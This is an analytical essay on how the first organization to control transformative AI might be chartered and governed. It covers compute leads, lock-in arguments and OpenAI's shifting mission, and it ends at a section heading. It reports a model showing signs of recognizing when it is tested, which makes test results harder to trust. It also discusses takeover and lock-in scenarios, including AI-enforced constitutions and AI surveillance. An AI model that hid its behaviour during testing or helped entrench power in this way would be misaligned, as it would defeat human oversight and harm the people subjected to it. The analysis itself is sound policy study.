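# The founding charter and governance of the first organization to control transformative AI

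## What the first organization would control, and who it might be

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. No system had done so by the end of November 2026, but several companies were trying to build one. A company, government or group of governments may be the first to control such a system. The founding rules of that organization would cover matters usually left to constitutions: who gives orders, who can overrule them, and who shares in an income that might be very large relative to the rest of the economy.

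A charter, in the broad sense, is the set of founding documents that state an organization's purpose, its powers, how it makes decisions and who may amend the rules. For a company, these are the certificate of incorporation, the bylaws and any binding agreements with shareholders. A government agency has a statute instead, and a joint body of states has a treaty. A well-known example is the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles that the American AI developer OpenAI published in 2018. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition concerns what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by the resulting change in the world, which could come years after AGI as firms reorganize around the new machines.

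A company's board is a small group of directors who appoint the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the interest of someone else or of a stated purpose. In an ordinary company, they owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. OpenAI's operating company and its rival Anthropic are both PBCs.

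### What control would consist of

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. The leading developers therefore keep the file and sell only the use of the model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to Claude Fable 5.2, its top public model, and $40 per million that the model returns. Other developers publish their weights, making their models "open-weight". Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, so an organization that published the weights of a transformative system would permanently lose control over who could run or modify it.

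Weights are of little use without computing power, which determines how many copies of a model can run at once and how fast the developer can train the next one. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Chips stand in large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so a government can restrict them more easily than it can restrict a file. This can give a state a veto over part of what a company controls, even if the state owns none of it. In late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres rent out computing power, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reportedly postponed releases for lack of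 hardware.

The organization would also choose what to train successor systems to do, including whose instructions they follow and what they refuse. Anthropic already sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is available to the public, while Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, goes mainly to organizations that pass Anthropic's checks. These choices matter more if AI systems design their successors, because a mistake in one generation could carry into the next. People might also hand the decisions over to AI altogether. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* in late 2026 that many people who had begun to discuss the question opposed giving the future to AI. Many of them also thought that there would be strong pressure to do so once superintelligence existed, and that every known alternative also had serious faults.

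If a system could do most paid work, its owner could also collect part of what employers now spend on wages and spend it on more chips. Whoever controls that money would therefore influence how long the organization keeps its lead.

All of this assumes that the people in charge can direct the system. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He presents these numbers as his beliefs, without a model behind them. Even so, the risk matters for a charter, because rules about who directs the system would have no effect if nobody could control it.

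### A company, a government or a coalition

In late 2026, all the leading AI developers were companies. A company can write nearly anything it likes into its charter within the law of the jurisdiction where it incorporates, though shareholders with enough votes can usually change the charter later. Its money comes from customers and from investors, who expect a return and so put steady pressure on the company to weaken or remove any clause that costs money. Regulators and courts can intervene from outside. The general public has no vote in the company, and most of the people its products would affect don't live in the country whose law governs it.

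A project inside one government would rest on a statute or an executive order, subject to that country's constitution. Taxes would pay for it, so it could survive without a product to sell. On paper it is more accountable than a company, because legislators can question its officials and voters can remove the government. Secrecy weakens both checks, and much of a project with military uses would be secret. A state also already has police and an army, so the AI system would add to powers that no company has. Hardly anyone outside the country's own institutions could hold the project to its founding rules.

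The third candidate is a coalition of states with a treaty as its charter, a budget funded by its members, and some system of voting among governments. It could give a say to countries that have no leading AI developer of their own. Citizens could influence it only through their own governments, and it could not act until those governments agreed.

The evidence so far favours American companies. Epoch AI found that developers in the United States have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Other candidates are still possible. A government could buy a leading developer, take control of it in an emergency or become its dominant customer, and the resulting organization's charter would come partly from company law and partly from public law. A coalition is further behind, since it would have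 to obtain model weights and most of its chips.

### How large the leads were in 2026

Whether there will be a single first organization depends on how far ahead the leader is when AI becomes transformative. Epoch AI measured how long each leading model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The 17 models that led from then until June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead among them, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

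Companies have held the lead for longer than the seven-week median suggests, because that figure is for individual models and a company can replace its own model at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 overtook it, so the company led continuously for more than six months between September 2024 and March 2025. Epoch's method also shortens the leads, because it counts any rise in score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. Counting only clear changes of leader would lengthen several of the leads moderately.

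In autumn 2026, the leading companies' models had similar scores on Epoch AI's index. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave 169 points to both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is worth roughly four months of progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The two new models held the top two places on the index when Hong (2026) tested them on office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

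Who is ahead also depends on the measure. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. On another index, from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 led in November with 65 points at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models tied at 62, as thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 seventh in a ranking by users' blind votes for the week of 16 to 22 November. Such votes measure what people like, so they are weak evidence of who is closest to transformative AI. Skill in software engineering and research is probably a better guide, because developers can use it to build the next model.

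Published scores are also limited to the models that outsiders can test. Developers use new models internally before release and hold some back from the public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offered its most capable security model only to approved customers. The actual gap between two companies could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their published scores.

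Open-weight models also limit anyone's lead, because once they reach a capability, everybody with the hardware has it. Epoch AI put their average lag behind the closed frontier at four months, or eight points, in the first months of 2026. (At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months, so points convert only loosely into time.) In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, down from six to ten months for earlier open models.

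These lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese models, many of them open-weight, to fall as much as nine months behind as chips become scarcer and American developers get better at stopping rivals from training on their models' output. Even the longest of these estimates puts the followers less than two years behind.

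### Could a short lead become a large one?

If transformative AI arrived under these conditions, several companies would probably have it within months of each other, and the first organization would be one of a few competitors. The main counterargument is that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves. Better algorithms would then produce more and better automated research systems, which would find still better algorithms. Christiano thinks that within six months of full automation, this loop could yield more algorithmic progress than the whole period since the Transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models.

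Nine years of progress in six months is a speed-up of about 18 times, so a seven-week lead would equal more than two years of progress at the old pace. The lead need not grow in calendar time, since a rival that ran the same process would reach the same point seven weeks later. But during those weeks the leader's systems would be far more capable than anyone else's, and the leader could use them to secure more chips or hold the rival back. Whether the lead became decisive would depend on how much anyone can do in the physical and political world in seven weeks, which no test of AI models measures.

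The loop itself is also uncertain, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last and automated researchers need computing power for their experiments. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity the world adds each quarter grows by about 2.5 times a year. That growth would not multiply the supply of chips many times over in six months, so nearly all of the speed-up would have to come from algorithms. Christiano calls the existing evidence very uncertain and says only that the feedback might be strong enough to overcome these limits.

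OpenAI has predicted that it might, within 18 months, have systems that can fully automate AI research. Christiano cites this forecast and gives a range of several months to several years. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical" on its own scale. It was the first model with that rating that the company had released. According to the same assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes any test result harder to trust.

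Results on real work are less impressive. In October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own research and design work, and none could reliably meet its standard. The models did best at coding and data analysis and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results, which would be a large part of an automated AI researcher's job. Hong's later test with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same outcome. Fable 5.2 did score above the earlier trend on the Capabilities Index, as expected if AI were already speeding up AI research. But Bogaart and colleagues warn that this is a single data point.

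One organization could therefore reach transformative AI clearly ahead of the others, but as of late 2026 none appears on course to. Nobody can say which company it would be, and that might become clear only a few weeks before its lead was too large to contest. By then the people in charge would have little reason to accept new limits on themselves. This is the practical reason for every organization that might get there to settle its rules beforehand, and to write rules that still make sense if two or three arrive together.

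### What the drafters have to settle

Anyone who drafts such a charter faces doubt about whether founding rules can shape events for decades or longer. If they can, the drafters have to state what the organization is for and whom it serves, then decide who holds final authority. In a company, that could be a nonprofit board, independent trustees, the founders or a parent company. In a public project, it could be one government or several. The drafters also have to say who can stop a dangerous training run or release, and whether the organization should promise to stop competing and help a rival that is closer to building transformative AI.

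The organization could pledge extreme profits in advance, cap what its investors earn, give a stake to a foundation or spread ownership widely. The drafters also have to decide what say to give people who have no share in the organization but are affected by its decisions. Finally, someone must be able to enforce all these rules against the organization's leaders, and the charter has to name who may change the rules.

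## How founding rules could shape the long run

Most founding documents lose influence over time. The founders die, later leaders read the text differently, and a competitor or a government may displace the organization. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that an organization in control of advanced AI could avoid this, so that choices from its first years might still matter centuries or even millions of years later.

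Such an outcome is usually called lock-in, meaning that a feature of the world becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) gives a more exact definition, in which the feature's long-run outcome is notably uncertain before lock-in and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real chance afterwards. This definition includes cases in which people could still change something but almost certainly never will. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) treats these as some of the central cases.

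### The premises of the argument

Lock-in on a world scale requires one organization to get far ahead of everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to the book, Katja Grace explains that such an advantage depends on the gap in capability between the leading project and its rivals. The gap widens if AI improves very fast and narrows if ideas spread or a government takes the gains. Leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead, so a normal lead would be decisive only if capabilities rose enormously within that time.

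The leader might then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Examples in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if it had the technology to prevent internal challenges. Such stability may not require world domination. MacAskill points out that a single country could lock in its constitution within its own borders, and that two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them.

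AI would also have to preserve the institution's goals better than writing does. Nobody can ask the writers of an old text what they would have thought about a new technology, but an AI system that had learned the founders' intentions in detail could answer such questions. Computers could store that system without loss. If the institution keeps several copies and compares them, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. If the copies are on different continents, no local disaster could destroy them all.

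The institution would then need staff who carried out these goals faithfully. Human soldiers and officials have their own ambitions, and regimes often fall when they defect. AI systems could replace them, but only if someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this problem. A dominant institution could use only human-level systems and spend heavily on checking them, since it could stop anyone else from using more capable ones.

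Finally, outside events must not destroy the institution. Governments have fallen to invasion, disputed successions, new technology and rebellion. Hitler claimed his Reich would last a thousand years, but it fell to invasion after 12. An institution with no military rival and a loyal AI workforce would be much less exposed to all of these threats.

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, give it authority over military and police machines, and store copies of it in several places. From time to time, the power would reload the original system to check that later versions still have the same goals. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

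Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to bring it about. They consider their arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, and those about alignment and lasting loyalty somewhat less certain. Holden Karnofsky, whose "most important century" blog series relies partly on lock-in, was more doubtful of his own case. He called his main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future will be to shrink by about a third this century, which would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

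### Values trained into successor systems

If AI systems designed and tested their successors, they would judge those successors by the standards they had inherited. A rule about whose orders to obey could then pass from model to model without anyone deciding on it again.

Human values change partly because children don't fully inherit their parents' views. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. He expects most new minds after AGI to be AI systems, whose preferences somebody will have chosen. A dictator in such a world might not need surveillance, because citizens designed to support him would do so sincerely. A democracy could also entrench one generation's moral opinions by training every new mind to share them.

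How much of this influence the organization keeps depends on how it sells its systems. Grace notes that an AI company might let many customers adapt its models to their own goals. The models could then do most of the world's work while the company had little control over the results. But if every copy kept some loyalty to the company that customers couldn't remove, the company's values would spread with its products.

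### A growing share of resources

Suppose that an organization holds 10% of the world's resources and increases them by 30% a year, while everyone else's grow by 20%. The ratio between the two starts at 1 to 9 and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.20, or about 1.083, every year. After *t* years the organization's share is

1 / (1 + 9 × (1.20/1.30)^*t*).

This gives the organization a share of about 36% after 20 years and 73% after 40, passing one half after about 27 years. Everyone else has nearly 1,500 times their original resources after 40 years, but they lose relative power, including the ability to outbid the organization for anything in limited supply.

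The result depends heavily on the growth gap:

| Assumption | Share after 20 years | Share after 40 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30% against 20% throughout | 36% | 73% |
| The gap closes after 10 years | 20% | 20% |
| Taxes lower the organization's growth to 25% | 20% | 36% |
| Ordinary growth: 3% against 2% | 12% | 14% |

The first row assumes that the gap lasts 40 years and that nobody taxes the organization, seizes its property or copies its methods. A yearly tax of about 7.7% on all its assets would cut its growth to 20% and stop its share from rising.

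The growth rates are also far above historical rates. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, but at 20% growth, doubling takes less than four. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in the world's total annual output. Growth in this example starts at 21% and approaches 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, judged explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but found no basis for high confidence, partly because regulation and physical bottlenecks might slow growth.

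Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) offers an explanation for how a gap between economies could persist. If output can buy more AI workers and robots, which produce still more output, the growth rate itself may rise with the size of the economy. Davidson models this as *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate, so the largest economy keeps pulling away.

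Countries that trade freely grow like one large economy, so a country with 25% of world output would fall behind if the other 75% traded among themselves. An organization with 10% would likewise fall behind unless it had better technology than everyone else and stopped others from copying it. Davidson thinks the United States could exceed half of world output after developing AGI and then outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

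He considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then more than half of the world's physical capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, its factories and machines would have to double every month, but he estimated one doubling a year for the period just after AGI. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI rapidly improved itself first.

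A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep an enormous advantage after others caught up technologically, provided it could defend its claims.

### Control over who may compete

An organization can also stay ahead by blocking its competitors. Bostrom expected that the holder of a decisive lead could use its technology to stop others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security. A company could buy up most of the world's AI chips or lobby for regulations that favour it. A government could ban exports or decide who gets a licence to train large models.

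Such measures are easy to defend because some of them would also prevent disasters. If widely available AI made it possible to build biological weapons, the leader would have good reason to inspect other developers and perhaps close some down. MacAskill observes that such surveillance would also protect the people running it from political challengers. A safety rule could leave one organization without competitors long after the original danger had passed.

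Finnveden and colleagues argue that permanent control would not be very expensive. A dominant institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming similarly powerful or leaving for space. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. If the price kept falling and AI made the world much richer, the institution could assign an AI observer to every person for a small fraction of total economic output. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

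### The power to write the next rules

Founding rules also influence who writes the rules that replace them. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are secure in power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could come well before anyone had the technology for permanent control.

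Seven terms of this kind would add up to 1,270 years, but to have a good chance of keeping power indefinitely, the leaders would need their risk of losing it to fall over time. With a constant 5% risk in each term, they would have a 70% chance of keeping power through all seven, and would almost certainly lose it eventually. If the risk started at 5% and halved every term, they would have about a 90% chance of never losing power.

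The early steps could look routine, such as a board choosing its own successors or deciding which AI system advises on what the charter means. Finnveden and colleagues add that a group need not know at the start what it wants to make permanent. It could stabilize its position first and settle on its values over the following centuries.

### Why lock-in might fail

Kokotajlo (2019) summarized the objection that rivals would catch up. According to this objection, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI would therefore spread through trade and theft, as the Industrial Revolution did, and weaker powers would form coalitions against the leader. In a contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to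 outcompete the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. A company spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same output.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that secrets may become easier to keep, because once AI systems did the research, no human would know the sensitive details and a rival would have nobody to recruit as a spy. The commenter thought that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years (or maybe months) and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Davidson still expects technology to spread by default. For example, competing American AI companies would want to sell their services to German manufacturers, and the resulting robots and factories would be in Germany. Copying would be much easier to prevent if the leader had no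 domestic competitors and was willing to give up foreign sales.

Governments might also overrule a company before its lead became decisive. Christiano thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to take other people's. Davidson agrees that a state would have strong national security reasons to intervene, although the company could lobby against this and try to make the government dependent on its services. Intervention would end the company's independence, but the state would then hold the models and computing power, and officials could lock in their own choices in the same ways. The prospect of intervention is therefore good evidence against permanent rule by a company, but much weaker evidence against lock-in.

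Leaders can also amend a charter or ignore it. The main reply is that AI systems could refuse orders that violated the charter, as in MacAskill's example of an AI-enforced constitution. But somebody has to train the systems to do this and then give up the ability to retrain them. Until then, a charter depends on courts, directors and employees who are willing to uphold it. The rules are therefore easiest to change while the organization is building its lead.

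The last objection is that organizations drift from their original aims as staff turn over and circumstances change. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Ending ageing alone would therefore do little to stabilize a regime.

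The values of AI staff could drift too. Human values seem to be a tangle of habits and intuitions, and if an AI system's values are similar, learning new facts might alter them. Finnveden and colleagues propose frequent resets to a tested version, supervision by copies that have learned less, and majority votes among copies with different experiences. An institution that still feared drift could ban certain philosophical questions or even halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think these methods would more likely than not practically eliminate internal drift. Nobody has tried them on an institution of any size, and an organization racing against rivals would struggle to adopt the stricter ones without falling behind.

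### What would persist: choices or the charter?

An organization's early choices could persist for a very long time even if its written charter did not. Suppose a charter commits a company to benefiting humanity, but its engineers train every model to obey the chief executive. If all later systems inherited that training, obedience to that office would outlast the company, and the charter's statement of purpose might have had no effect.

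The literature on lock-in mostly concerns values. MacAskill says he cares much more about whether values persist than whether a particular regime does. His best historical example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have survived more than two centuries in a modified but recognizable form. He thinks these values could last far longer if the United States led in superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on them. The example supports the idea that a founding text can preserve values, but it is a single case, chosen because it lasted. The Constitution also needed amendments, courts and the backing of a powerful country.

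The charter itself would persist only if the organization trained its AI systems to follow the text, and those systems would have to interpret it. A phrase such as "benefit all of humanity" settles very few cases. The systems would learn what it meant from examples, so much would depend on who supplied them, and two organizations with identical charters could end up with very different rules.

A charter is more likely to have lasting effects through the people it puts in charge than through its text. For the first few years, it can determine who approves the training of a new model, who controls the income and who may admit competitors. If lock-in happens, those people will make many of the choices that persist, including some that the drafters never considered. Claims that a charter will bind the distant future therefore need more evidence than claims that it will influence a few early decisions.

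### Fixing answers early or keeping options open

Drafters who take lock-in seriously might want to make some rules permanent themselves. Permanent protection for basic human rights seems attractive, as does a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilization, since the ban would only have to fail once for that to happen. Leaving everything open is also risky, because a later, worse regime could lock in its own values. MacAskill notes that people with very different ideologies can all use this reasoning to justify holding on to power.

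The case against settling questions early is that the drafters may be wrong. In a world of many states, people can emigrate from a badly run country or copy a better one. Bostrom warns that these remedies would be unavailable under a bad singleton, where "all the eggs are in one basket". An organization with no serious rivals would be in a similar position, and its leaders would rarely have to defend their moral views against critics.

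Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every source of change except those its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The most ambitious version is the "long reflection", which Toby Ord discusses in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make the risk of permanent catastrophe very low. It would then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, considering what to do with the future before making any irreversible choice.

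A long reflection would require a good deal of lock-in at the start. Somebody would have to stop factions from acting early, decide who took part and choose the AI systems that advised them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a smaller group in power could follow the same process without the rest of humanity. The order in which people hear arguments might also change what they conclude. Some decisions may have to be made before the reflection ends. If states or companies could claim resources in space while the discussion continued, the strongest would take the most, so the participants would need an agreement on property in space before they had worked out what a fair one would be.

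## Writing the purpose and naming whom the organization serves

A purpose clause states what an organization is for and whose interests it serves. Directors rely on it when no specific rule covers a decision. OpenAI's purpose is the best-documented example in AI because the organization has had to describe it in tax filings since 2016 and has changed the wording several times.

### The OpenAI Charter, phrase by phrase

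In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The rest of the document lists principles under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and a cooperative orientation.

The Charter's definition of AGI, which includes the test of "most economically valuable work", would help decide when its commitments about AGI begin to apply. Suppose a system does all office work better than people but can't repair a pipe or nurse a patient. Whether it is AGI depends on whether office work makes up more than half of valuable work, and on whether one counts tasks, hours or wages. The definition also leaves open whether the system must beat the average worker or the best one, and who decides. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which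 doesn't mention work or autonomy. A company that can switch between definitions has some choice over when its duties begin.

The word "ensure" defines the mission as an outcome, and OpenAI would also consider it fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve that outcome. Directors who took this seriously could not defend a risky decision just by showing that the company needed it to survive. They could still argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build transformative AI first, and the Charter provides no test for that claim.

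The phrase "benefits all of humanity" rules out running AGI purely for shareholders or for one nation, but it is much less useful for choosing between plans that benefit people unequally. In a world of 8 billion people, one plan might give 90% of them an extra $1,000 a year but cost the other 10% $1,000 each, while a second gives everyone $300. The first plan has a net gain of $6.4 trillion and the second $2.4 trillion, but only the second benefits every person. If each winner under the first plan paid about $144 to the losers, everyone would be at least $300 better off, but the Charter does not require such compensation. It also leaves open how much weight to give people not yet born.

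OpenAI also promises to avoid "enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Because the promise covers AI in general, it applies to systems already on sale. It would give directors a reason to refuse a customer who wanted help rigging an election. Other cases are harder to judge, because every large sale gives the buyer some advantage and the Charter sets no threshold for "unduly". The promise also concerns uses of AI, so it may not limit the power OpenAI would gain simply by owning the best system.

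OpenAI's most direct statement of whom it serves is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Directors who followed it would have to refuse investors who wanted an early release that endangered the public. But a fiduciary normally serves someone identifiable, such as a child with a trust fund, whose guardian can demand accounts or go to court on the child's behalf. Humanity has no such guardian, and its members want incompatible things. A related promise to minimize conflicts of interest would support barring a director from voting on a contract with a supplier she partly owned. It is less useful against a conflict that nearly everyone in the company shares, such as the hope that their stock will rise.

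Under the heading of long-term safety, OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to spreading that research among other developers. This commitment would favour giving a rival a new safety technique, but it sets no budget and does not require OpenAI to hold back a system until the research is complete. Under the same heading, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to assist it instead.

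The principle of technical leadership requires OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI therefore could not become a pure safety institute without abandoning this principle, but it is unclear how close to the cutting edge it must stay. The principle is the easiest part of the Charter to cite in support of a commercial decision, because almost anything that raises money for chips helps a developer keep up. If a rival released a powerful model without safeguards, the leadership principle would favour matching it and the safety principle would favour waiting, and the Charter does not rank the two.

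Under the last heading, OpenAI commits to working with other research and policy institutions and to providing public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research, but OpenAI warned that it would publish less over time because of safety and security concerns. Publication was therefore never a permanent duty. The warning does not identify who decides whether a result is dangerous or merely valuable to competitors.

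### The mission in the tax filings

American nonprofits file a yearly tax return that includes a short description of their mission. The tax authority can use the description to judge whether an organization still deserves its exemption, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, points out. He compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and found these changes:

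| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits widely and evenly; share plans openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the promise of openness |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build general-purpose AI itself, and develop and deploy safe AI technology |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
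| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with one sentence: ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The loss of "safely" attracted the most attention. Gioino (2026) writes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every earlier filing contained the word, but in the texts she reprints it appears only for 2022 and 2023. Earlier versions referred to "safe" AI technology. The 2024 edit also removed the independence from financial return and the aim of distributing benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. These losses matter more to the question of whom the organization serves, since even distribution is a much more exact standard than benefit to all.

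The new sentence was the one OpenAI had used in its Charter since 2018, so the edit is weak evidence of a new aim. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability who first noticed the deletion, was not persuaded. In an article published in Mint as *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, he linked the deletion to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, which gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on profits. He argued that it would be hard to hold boards accountable for safety if neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentioned it.

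One provision partly addresses his concern. On questions of safety and security, the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI Group, the operating company, requires directors to consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' interests, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. Directors therefore can't trade safety against profit, but the mission no longer mentions safety, so they still have to decide how much safety it requires.

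### The principles of April 2026 and the statement of November

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission sentence stayed the same. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June, but in its public policy agenda that month, the company described the five principles as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026).

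The treatment of power changed most. In the Charter, OpenAI promised not to enable undue concentrations of power. Under the principle of democratization, it promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", and Altman adds that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, "not just" AI labs. This weighs against a board deciding alone how much unemployment to accept from a new model. But the principle doesn't specify which decisions it covers, who would vote or how, and "not just" still leaves the labs a role.

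Empowerment means giving users wide freedom, with caution where the risks are uncertain. Universal prosperity depends on cheap and plentiful AI, and perhaps on new economic models that governments would have to introduce. Under resilience, Altman expects periods when OpenAI must solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further. Adaptability allows the company to revise all of these principles, and Altman gives the example of trading some empowerment for more resilience. He promises transparency about when, how and why the principles change, but does not promise to ask anyone's permission.

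OpenAI's principles contain no fiduciary duty to humanity. They also omit the promise to step aside for a safer project, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), critics might read the pledge against concentrated power as a response to political pressure, because OpenAI had itself become one of the most powerful companies in the industry. The pledge would still have some value if that were the motive, but OpenAI might drop it once the pressure eased.

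On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the statement *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, even if developers align it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

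This goes beyond benefit to all. The mission might allow a system that left everyone healthy and rich but made every important decision itself. The statement would rule out such a system because humans would not be in control. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it, and thinks every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

The proposed measure is less settled. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one quarter would score 4, and one that predicted perfectly would score 1. The score depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so developers would have to agree on both. No score obviously marks the point where people lose control. In the post accompanying the statement,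 reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and he left society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

### Bostrom's principle and Anthropic's purpose

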